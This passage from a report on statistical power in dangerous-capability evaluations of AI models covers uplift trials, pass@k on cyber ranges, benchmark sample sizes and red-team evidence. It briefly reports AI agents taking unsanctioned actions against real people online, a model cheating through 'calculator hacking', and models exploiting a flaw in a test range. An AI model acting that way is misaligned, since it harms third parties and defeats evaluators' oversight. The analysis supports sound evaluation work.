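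The laboratory trial shows why the margin has to be set before the results are known. Anyone who picks one now can see which choice would clear the models. The upper bound on the rise was 6.9 points, which would pass a margin of 10 points but fail one of 5. The upper bound on the ratio was 2.62, which would pass the 2.8 that Anthropic used for written plans but fail a margin of 2. The data rule out the 21.6-point rise that the team had planned to detect, but not the same improvement expressed as a ratio, about 2.15.

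A margin in percentage points also has a loophole. If the tasks were so hard that nobody in either group of about 76 completed them, the upper bound on the difference would be roughly 5 points, and the developer could claim to have ruled out a larger difference, even though a trial in which nobody succeeds cannot show whether AI helps. The developer could guard against this by requiring a minimum success rate in the control group, or by adding a third group with a human tutor to check that the trial can detect help.

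Setting criteria in advance is not enough if they require evaluators to prove uplift rather than rule it out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. They rightly insist on specifying who counts as a novice, which threats to test and what counts as material uplift. But they define material uplift as an improvement both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed it only for radiological weapons. Under this rule, a trial with too few participants would also tend to clear a model in the other three areas.

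Trials that test whether a rise stays within a set margin still need many participants. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a developer needs about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. If AI raises the success rate to 7%, which is still within the margin, the developer needs about 980 per group.

### Cost, speed and scarce participants

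Developers have good reasons for running small trials. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh, and also paid for secure premises, software and specialist graders. It limited the number of participants because every such trial teaches more people about biological threats. The laboratory trial largely avoided that problem by using safe stand-ins, but it took far more time. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, so a trial with 870 people would need up to about 136,000 hours of laboratory time.

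Rare successes are even harder to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people with AI access as a reasonable starting point for observing uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one such case.

Large trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, says uplift studies are extremely resource-intensive and may not be feasible for every model. It suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI in general. Developers could then share the cost of a large trial, but they would need another argument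 to apply its result to a newer, more capable model.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. The predictions could not be better than the trials behind them, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider too small. Trials also need fewer participants if the same people work first without AI and then with it, because this removes much of the variation between individuals. Gupta and colleagues did this with one group, but no group spent a second day revising without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day.

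A developer that cannot run a large trial can still report honestly on a small one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state clearly what an uplift experiment does and does not have the statistical power to show, especially when limited resources lead to a small sample.

Judging small trials too harshly could discourage developers from running any. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Those six included OpenAI, whose study was by then 18 months old. A developer that runs no trial avoids criticism of its sample size, but it has less evidence about its model than Anthropic got from groups of 8 to 10.

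## Single attempts and repeated attempts in tests of cyberattack ability

Human participants are scarce, but a developer can have a model attempt the same computer break-in hundreds of times for little more than the cost of running it. Tests of cyberattack ability come in two main forms. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. In a cyber range, the model must chain many such steps into a complete attack on a simulated network.

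If a model succeeds at a break-in 2% of the time, a single attempt will miss that ability 98% of the time. Thirty attempts have only about a 45% chance of including at least one success, and it takes 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

### Estimating pass@k

If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This probability, known as pass@k, is also the statistical power of a k-attempt test that treats a single success as detecting the ability. If p is 2%, evaluators who stop after ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who makes 149 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

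Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. In 2021, OpenAI researchers who were testing models on programming problems introduced an estimator without this bias. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, then

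pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and C(7, 3) = 35 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Putting 30% into the simpler formula would have given 66%.

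| Attempts allowed (k) | Estimated pass@k after 3 successes in 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 3 | 71% | 19% to 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 29% to 99% |
| 8 | 100% | 42% to 100% |

The last estimate is 100% because only seven of the ten attempts failed, so any group of eight must include a success. The estimator is right on average over many tests, but its estimate from a single test of ten attempts can be far off.

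### Three complete runs in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and did so in three of its ten attempts.

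If the model's true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing to complete the range, and three attempts would have had a 34% chance of all failing. If the true rate was 7%, the bottom of the interval, three attempts would all have failed about 80% of the time, and ten attempts about half the time. AISI could then easily have reported that no model had completed the range.

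Three successes prove that Mythos Preview could complete the attack under these conditions, whatever the sample size, but they are much weaker evidence about how it compares with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 also made ten attempts and never completed the range. If the two models were equally able and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would have all three about 11% of the time. The number of steps completed gives some further evidence, because it distinguishes a near miss from an early failure. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

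AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. This increase could also be due to luck, since two equally able versions would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had failed to complete. If the earlier version had also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower, two equally able versions would produce an improvement this large across both ranges only about 3% of the time.

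The earlier null result on Cooling Tower was easy to misread. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. AISI pointed out that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Equal scores don't show equal ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to The Decoder, and in three of ten according to AISI's later report. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who cited GPT-5.5's similar results on several cyber benchmarks as a reason to doubt Anthropic's alarm about Mythos. The evidence for parity on The Last Ones is weak, because three successes in ten for each model are compatible with a true gap in success rate of roughly 36 percentage points in either direction.

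### A harder range and a clearer result

By December 2026, AISI had a range on which small samples gave much clearer answers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a more secure simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

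Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 78%. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, but this figure excludes unfinished runs and would be too high if the model was failing when they stopped. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A dozen attempts can be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold if it has done so by a wide margin. But if a model failed all twelve, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%.

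More attempts would have been affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At that price, the 149 attempts needed to detect a 2% success rate would cost about $12,700. Zero Energy is more expensive. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, so 149 runs would cost around $64,000. Evaluators also need to maintain the range and check the records of each run, but many runs can proceed at once. Cost is therefore a much weaker defence of a small sample here than in human trials.

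### Different counts behind similar scores

Developers' system cards report success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a pass@30 score of about 100% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, but a pass@1 score of 66% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 reports pass@12 on capture-the-flag challenges, based on 16 attempts at each challenge.

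The number of attempts counted can greatly change a score. If a model solves a challenge once in 16 attempts, its estimated pass@1 is 6% and its estimated pass@12 is 75%. A model that solves every challenge exactly once in 30 attempts has a pass@30 score of 100%, the same as a model that never fails. To tell these two models apart, readers need the number of successes and attempts on each task.

AISI has varied the number of attempts by model and length of run. In its April results, Opus 4.5 had 15 attempts at The Last Ones with up to 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) but five with up to 100 million. Models kept making progress as the limit rose, so Opus 4.5 had the fewest attempts at the limit where it was most likely to succeed. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 17% chance of failing all five.

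The length of each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On difficult exam questions, the average success rate rose from 42% for one attempt to 61% for at least one success in ten. On research-level mathematics it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A developer could therefore report results from many attempts and still miss an ability because it stopped each attempt too early.

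### Why more attempts do not replace more tasks

The Astra models solved Zero Energy 23 times, all on the same network. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Another hundred runs on the same range would have had the same flaw. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud identity provider, so even a precise estimate of the models' success rate there would be weak evidence of how they would do against most companies' networks.

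How much information repeated attempts add depends on how closely their results are correlated. Suppose evaluators give a model m attempts at each of T tasks, and let ρ be the correlation between attempts at the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). The attempts are then worth approximately

T × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. The set of 70 cyber tasks that AISI used to compare models contains eight at expert level, and each model made five attempts at each task. If ρ were 0.5, the 40 expert-level attempts would be worth about 13 independent ones. Raising the number of attempts per task to 100 would increase that only to about 16, which is the most that eight tasks could ever provide at this correlation. Doubling the number of tasks would double it.

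Miller recommends clustering the errors by task, by adding up each task's deviations from the overall average score before squaring them. Suppose a model solves four of the eight expert tasks every time and never solves the other four. Treating the 40 attempts as independent gives a success rate of 50%, plus or minus 15 percentage points. Clustering by task widens the margin to 35 points, about the same as for a single attempt at each task.

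Even with clustering, the usual error formulas rely on the normal distribution, which works well for large samples but can fail badly for small ones, especially when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For three successes in ten attempts, the simplest formula gives a 95% interval of 2% to 58%, while the exact method gives 7% to 65%. For no successes in ten, the simplest formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the ability is absent.

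*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, software that supports several other methods for small AI evaluations, including a Bayesian one. According to the paper, the common practice of reporting no uncertainty is a far greater risk than choosing a less suitable method.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of the AI model. In a simple version, the log-odds of success on task j (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

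a + b_j,

where a is the AI model's general ability and b_j is how much easier or harder task j is than average. The analyst assumes that the b_j values come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates how widely they vary. That spread determines how much the result would change with a different set of tasks.

These statistical models share information across tasks. If an AI model fails all five attempts at one challenge but solves most similar ones, its estimated success rate on the failed challenge will be low but above zero. This is more sensible than treating five failures as proof that the challenge is impossible. However, it assumes that the tasks are alike in the relevant way, so success on the other challenges is a poor guide if the failed one requires a skill that none of them test.

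In 2025, AISI released HiBayES, a software package for hierarchical models of evaluation results. To compare task lengths in its 2026 report on cyber progress, it used a simpler method, the hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly redrew the tasks, and the runs within each task, 1,000 times and recalculated its estimate each time. The spread of these estimates reflects both the choice of tasks and how much the AI model's results vary between runs of the same task.

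The bootstrap can only reuse results that AISI already had. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Resampling these results always gives perfect scores, but six successes on six tasks are compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on such tasks. AISI acknowledged that a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower its estimates.

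The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published similar guidance in 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how evaluators can use generalized linear mixed models, a family of hierarchical models, to estimate the difficulty of individual test items and separate the sources of variation in a score. That would help a developer decide whether to pay for more tasks or more attempts. NIST also sought comments on a separate draft about running automated tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

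### From a small test to a billion uses

Some dangers depend on what a model does across all its uses, rather than on what one determined attacker can do with it. In one challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in ten runs. At that average rate, a test of ten runs would have missed the behaviour about 43% of the time. The average also combines models that behaved very differently, since 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

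The problem is worse for much rarer behaviours. If a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful answers, a rate of about 0.3% is still plausible, which would mean three million harmful answers in a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) tries to forecast such risks using far fewer than a billion queries.

They began with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the behaviour in question. For a specific harmful text, an evaluator can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the text to appear. The calculation can therefore distinguish a query with a risk of one in a thousand from one with a risk of one in a billion, even when both produce harmless answers and would count as zero successes.

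The researchers then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample. They found that if q is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, log(−log q) tends to fall linearly with log n. They fitted the line to the riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of e^−16, or about one in nine million, of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of e^−8, or about one in 3,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the probability is e^−4, or about one in 55, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and about one in seven for the riskiest of 100,000. Developers could therefore use a small test that produces no harmful answers to predict the risk at a larger scale.

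Jones and colleagues found that their method could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis as the number of queries increased up to a thousandfold. They did not give uncertainty estimates for the forecasts, but suggested adding them and checking whether the test captures the most extreme queries. The forecasts also depend on future queries being similar to those in the test. A developer might meet this condition by drawing test queries from past use, but it would not hold for an attacker who searches for an unusual prompt.

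The method would be hard to apply to a full cyberattack. An agent takes thousands of actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next, so there is no single text whose probability an evaluator could calculate beforehand. Partial scores, such as the number of steps completed, are a cruder way to detect an ability before the first complete success.

### How many attempts an attacker would get

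The case for allowing many attempts (a large k) is that attackers can retry. Someone looking for a vulnerability in widely used software can work on a private copy, where failed attempts use only time and computing power and no defender sees them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. One such success can matter more than a hundred failures because attackers can reuse the exploit against many targets.

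Attackers can often tell which attempt worked, because an exploit either opens the system or doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers and, in some runs, told them whether each was correct. On the difficult exam questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. The researchers consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as when a person can run the code.

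Pass@k counts a success even if the user could not have picked it out from the failures. A novice might have no way to tell one good written plan for making a biological weapon from 29 bad ones, in which case pass@30 would exaggerate the help the model gives. It would not exaggerate the model's help with an exploit in this way, because the user can run each attempt and see whether it works.

Failed attempts against live networks, though, can reveal the attacker. AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. If each failed attempt had a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out, an attacker with a 2% success rate per attempt would eventually succeed only 17% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. At a 30% success rate,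 that figure would be 81%. Pass@k with a large k would be close to 100% in both cases.

A criminal who attacks many companies has more chances than someone who needs to enter one particular network. With a 2% success rate per company, attacking 1,000 companies could produce about 20 break-ins. The appropriate k therefore depends on the number of targets as well as the number of attempts each target allows.

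The other objection to a large k is that a model can pass by luck. To exclude lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. This rule is reasonable for comparing generations of models but would be dangerous as a safety test, because it would count a task as out of reach 53% of the time for a model with a 30% success rate, and almost every time for a model with a 2% rate.

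A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing anything about the subject, and with enough attempts it almost certainly will. But it cannot realistically guess its way through a 32-step attack, so a rare success on a cyber range is normally a real attack that the model cannot yet repeat reliably. Evaluators still need to check that the model did not exploit a fault in the test. They should discount lucky guesses but count rare successes on a cyber range whenever the attacker would be able to retry.

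A developer can choose k, the number of attempts, based on the capability threshold. If the threshold concerns finding vulnerabilities in private copies of software, k should be as large as a plausible attacker's budget allows. If it concerns a covert attack on one defended network, a small k is more appropriate, and the cyber range used for the test should include defenders who can end the attempt.

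The developer must usually run more than k attempts to estimate the chance that an attacker with k attempts will succeed. Suppose an attacker can make 30 attempts at a task. If the model fails all 30 attempts in the developer's test, the 95% upper confidence bound on that attacker's chance of success is still 95%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one half, the developer would need 130 straight failures, and to show that it is below one in ten, about 850.

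## Two 2026 studies of whether published tests were large enough

Even a programme of tests can miss a model that crosses a capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how often this would happen. In one of their examples, a programme that checks every level of danger with the same modest sensitivity has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. That chance rises to 40% if the tests become much less sensitive just above the threshold, and exceeds 80% if they do so below it. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and said it was hard to work out how sensitive real evaluations are. Two papers from 2026 avoid this difficulty by assuming a rate of success or harm and calculating what a test of a given size could show about it.

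### Plans that can clear a model

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the model's success rate is below a threshold, p₀. Their exact test calculates the chance of each possible number of successes directly. The developer chooses the number of attempts and the largest number of successes at which it can still claim that the rate is below p₀.

Because this test reverses the usual starting assumption, its statistical power is the chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A power curve shows how that chance changes with the true success rate. The table gives points on the curves for four plans with a threshold of 1%. Each plan would clear a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% no more than 5% of the time.

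| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 0.1% | Chance of clearing a model at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 46% |
| 1,950 | 12 | over 99.9% | 81% |

A developer who plans fewer than 299 attempts cannot rule out a 1% success rate at the 95% confidence level, even if every attempt fails.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations or give the rates. Because the thresholds are implied, a different reading of the same policy could give a different threshold rate and a different verdict on the test.

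### Stopping early

They also propose a test that can stop early, based on the sequential probability ratio test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developer picks a second rate, p₁, that would be comfortably safe. After each attempt it calculates how many times likelier the results so far would be at p₁ than at p₀. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for the logarithm of this ratio after n attempts with S successes:

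S × log(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Suppose p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 0.1%. Each failed attempt raises the ratio by just under 1%, and each success divides it by ten. If the developer accepts roughly a 5% chance of clearing a model at p₀ and a 10% chance of not clearing one at p₁, it can clear the model once the ratio reaches 18 (0.90/0.05) and gives up if the ratio falls to about 0.11 (0.10/0.95).

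A model that always fails reaches the threshold of 18 after 320 attempts, about a third fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan with similar error rates. Each success adds about 254 to the number of failures required. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% in the number of attempts when the capability is absent. The 299-attempt plan is shorter still, but it would fail to clear a model with a 0.1% success rate about a quarter of the time.

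The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If it plans 299 attempts but runs a second batch whenever the first contains a success, its chance of clearing a model that succeeds 1% of the time rises from about 5% to about 10%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on how evaluators handled optional stopping and multiple comparisons.

### Several capabilities at once

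A developer that tests for ten capabilities has ten chances to clear one wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. With the Bonferroni correction, clearing each capability takes 528 attempts without a success, up from 299. The Simes method ranks the results and sets a limit for each according to its rank, which is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

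The Bonferroni correction made it harder to find that the model helped people in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, but here it makes it harder to clear a model, because the developer starts by assuming the danger is present. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) acknowledges that other corrections have more power, but defends Bonferroni because it gives a valid confidence interval for every measure and works with early stopping without extra assumptions.

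A developer needs no correction for running several tests if it will claim only that the model is below all ten thresholds, and only when every test supports that claim. It would make the claim wrongly only if a test missed a capability that was present, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the developer will often be unable to make the claim about a safe model. A model with a 0.1% success rate in all ten areas would get through ten separate 299-attempt tests without a success only about 5% of the time.

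### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how much a clean result should lower someone's belief that a model is unsafe. The tests are mostly sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, so the relevant measure is the harm rate, the share of prompts that produce such an answer. The same arithmetic applies to the rate of success at a dangerous task.

Let p_u be the harm rate of a model with elevated risk, p_s the lower harm rate of an acceptable model, and n the number of independent prompts. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the first model would produce it divided by the chance that the second would:

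[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of acceptable risk. Multiplying the pre-test odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the post-test odds.

Kaur considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, the unsafe model will give no harmful answers in 59% of tests and the acceptable one in 77%, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A clean result should therefore lower a 50% probability that the model is unsafe only to 44%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

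The strength of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator should approve the model only if the likelihood ratio is 0.01 or lower. The table shows how many clean prompts Kaur calculates are needed to meet this standard and two weaker ones, again assuming that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

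| Standard | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Let an unsafe model pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur also argues that finding no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than finding one, by a factor of 1.4 for 520 prompts at an unsafe rate of 1%. In that case both results suggest that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model should produce about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three. When the unsafe rate is below about 0.13%, a single harmful answer suggests that the model is unsafe and is stronger evidence than finding none.

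### Too small to compare, large enough to bound

Kaur then calculated whether eight published test suites were large enough to distinguish a model with a 0.5% harm rate from one with a 1% rate. Their power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench had 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

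These figures reflect the suites' sizes rather than their quality, because Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all of them. The suites at both ends of the range do not try to draw out harmful answers. XSTest uses safe prompts to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models would normally answer the same prompts, and comparing them prompt by prompt could increase the power. Half of the suites had adequate power for a more common harm, with a rate of 8%.

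Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. With 520 prompts, the comparison means distinguishing about five expected harmful answers from two or three, when both counts vary by chance. An upper bound of 1% requires only enough prompts that a model with a 1% harm rate would be unlikely to give no harmful answers. That takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174.

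For that reason, Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any in current system cards. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an unsafe model would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and even the largest suite 12% of the time.

### Harms too rare to count

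Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the unsafe harm rate is below about one in 72,000, that many clean answers would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by less than half. Kaur doesn't claim that any category of biological or chemical harm is that rare, because the true rates are largely unmeasured. But if one is, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

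The limit of 100,000 is debatable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. A million prompts would lower Kaur's boundary to about one in 720,000. But 100,000 attempts on a cyber range at $85 a run would cost $8.5 million, and an uplift trial with 100,000 people would be infeasible.

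Kaur's result also applies only to tests that count harmful answers, not to the forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which uses the probabilities of such answers.

Getting past the limit usually takes fewer resources with better elicitation than with more prompts. Kaur's team of experts, for example, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If three independent campaigns by this team all fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall more than a hundredfold. If the team instead succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make a red team's failure reassuring.

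To use this argument, a developer needs to measure how often its team succeeds on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the result. The developer also has to count campaigns rather than prompts. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has made one independent attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting this as a hundred attempts.

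### Related prompts and imperfect judges

Keller and colleagues warn that some ways of calculating benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty or rest on assumptions that evaluators don't recognise. Both 2026 studies assume independent attempts, but Kaur points out that real benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 within each, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide as much information as about 153 independent ones. The chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate would then be roughly 21% instead of 0.5%, so clustering could also weaken Kaur's more reassuring conclusion.

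Developers rarely publish enough to check this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer, but not how often a user would receive one.

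Grading errors also change a test's power. If an automated judge detects only half of the harmful answers, a model with a 1% harm rate appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and the chance that the judge flags nothing in 299 prompts rises from 5% to 22%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that corrects for such errors using a small set of human-checked answers. The test is more conservative when this set is small. A more accurate judge reduces the number of prompts needed.

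### Prompts from real use

Both studies also need test prompts that resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still match the prompts of someone trying to cause harm well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts for comparison.

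Williams and colleagues tried to solve the problem for ordinary use. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. In the same categories, OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time.

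The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The method also measures what models do for typical users, which is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get from them.

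### Thresholds that name no rate

All of these calculations need a numerical threshold, which most developers have not published. Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that it is hard to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, partly because thresholds may be fairly abstract. The post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises developers for usually not explaining why they think their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats.

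A test's power can be calculated only for a specified success rate. Suppose a developer's threshold is "significant help" and its model has failed ten attempts at a task. A critic who takes the threshold to mean a 1% success rate will say the test was far too small. The developer can reply that it meant 50%, in which case ten attempts would almost certainly have included a success. It can also object that the critic chose the 1% arbitrarily, much as *Improper Claims That Studies Lack Power, Made Without Specifying An Alternative Hypothesis* objects to power arguments in court. But the developer's 50% is just as arbitrary if it chose the figure after the test.

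A developer could derive a tolerable success rate from its own account of the threat. If it expected 1,000 serious attempts a year and would tolerate one success in a decade, the rate would be one in 10,000, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 test attempts with no successes. Translating this rate into a score on a proxy task is harder. Most people who can write a good plan for a biological weapon could not carry it out, so the tolerable success rate on a planning test might be much higher than one in 10,000, but nobody knows by how much.

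A critic can avoid choosing a precise success rate by using the most lenient reading the policy's wording allows. Ten failures in ten attempts leave open a success rate as high as 26%. If no reasonable person would deny that a model which succeeds one time in four gives significant help, the test was too small on any reading of the threshold. This argument fails against a test with 299 attempts that all failed, because people could reasonably dispute whether a success rate below 1% counts as significant help.

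As with the margin in an uplift trial, the developer can prevent much of this dispute by stating, before the test, the smallest rate it needs to detect. Kaur's reporting template includes this figure, which evaluators must not choose afterwards. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers how evaluators chose the sample size and the smallest detectable effect for the decisions they had to make. Publishing the figure would let outsiders calculate whether the test was large enough for the developer's chosen threshold, though it would not show that the threshold was right.

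## The EU Code of Practice, which names statistical power

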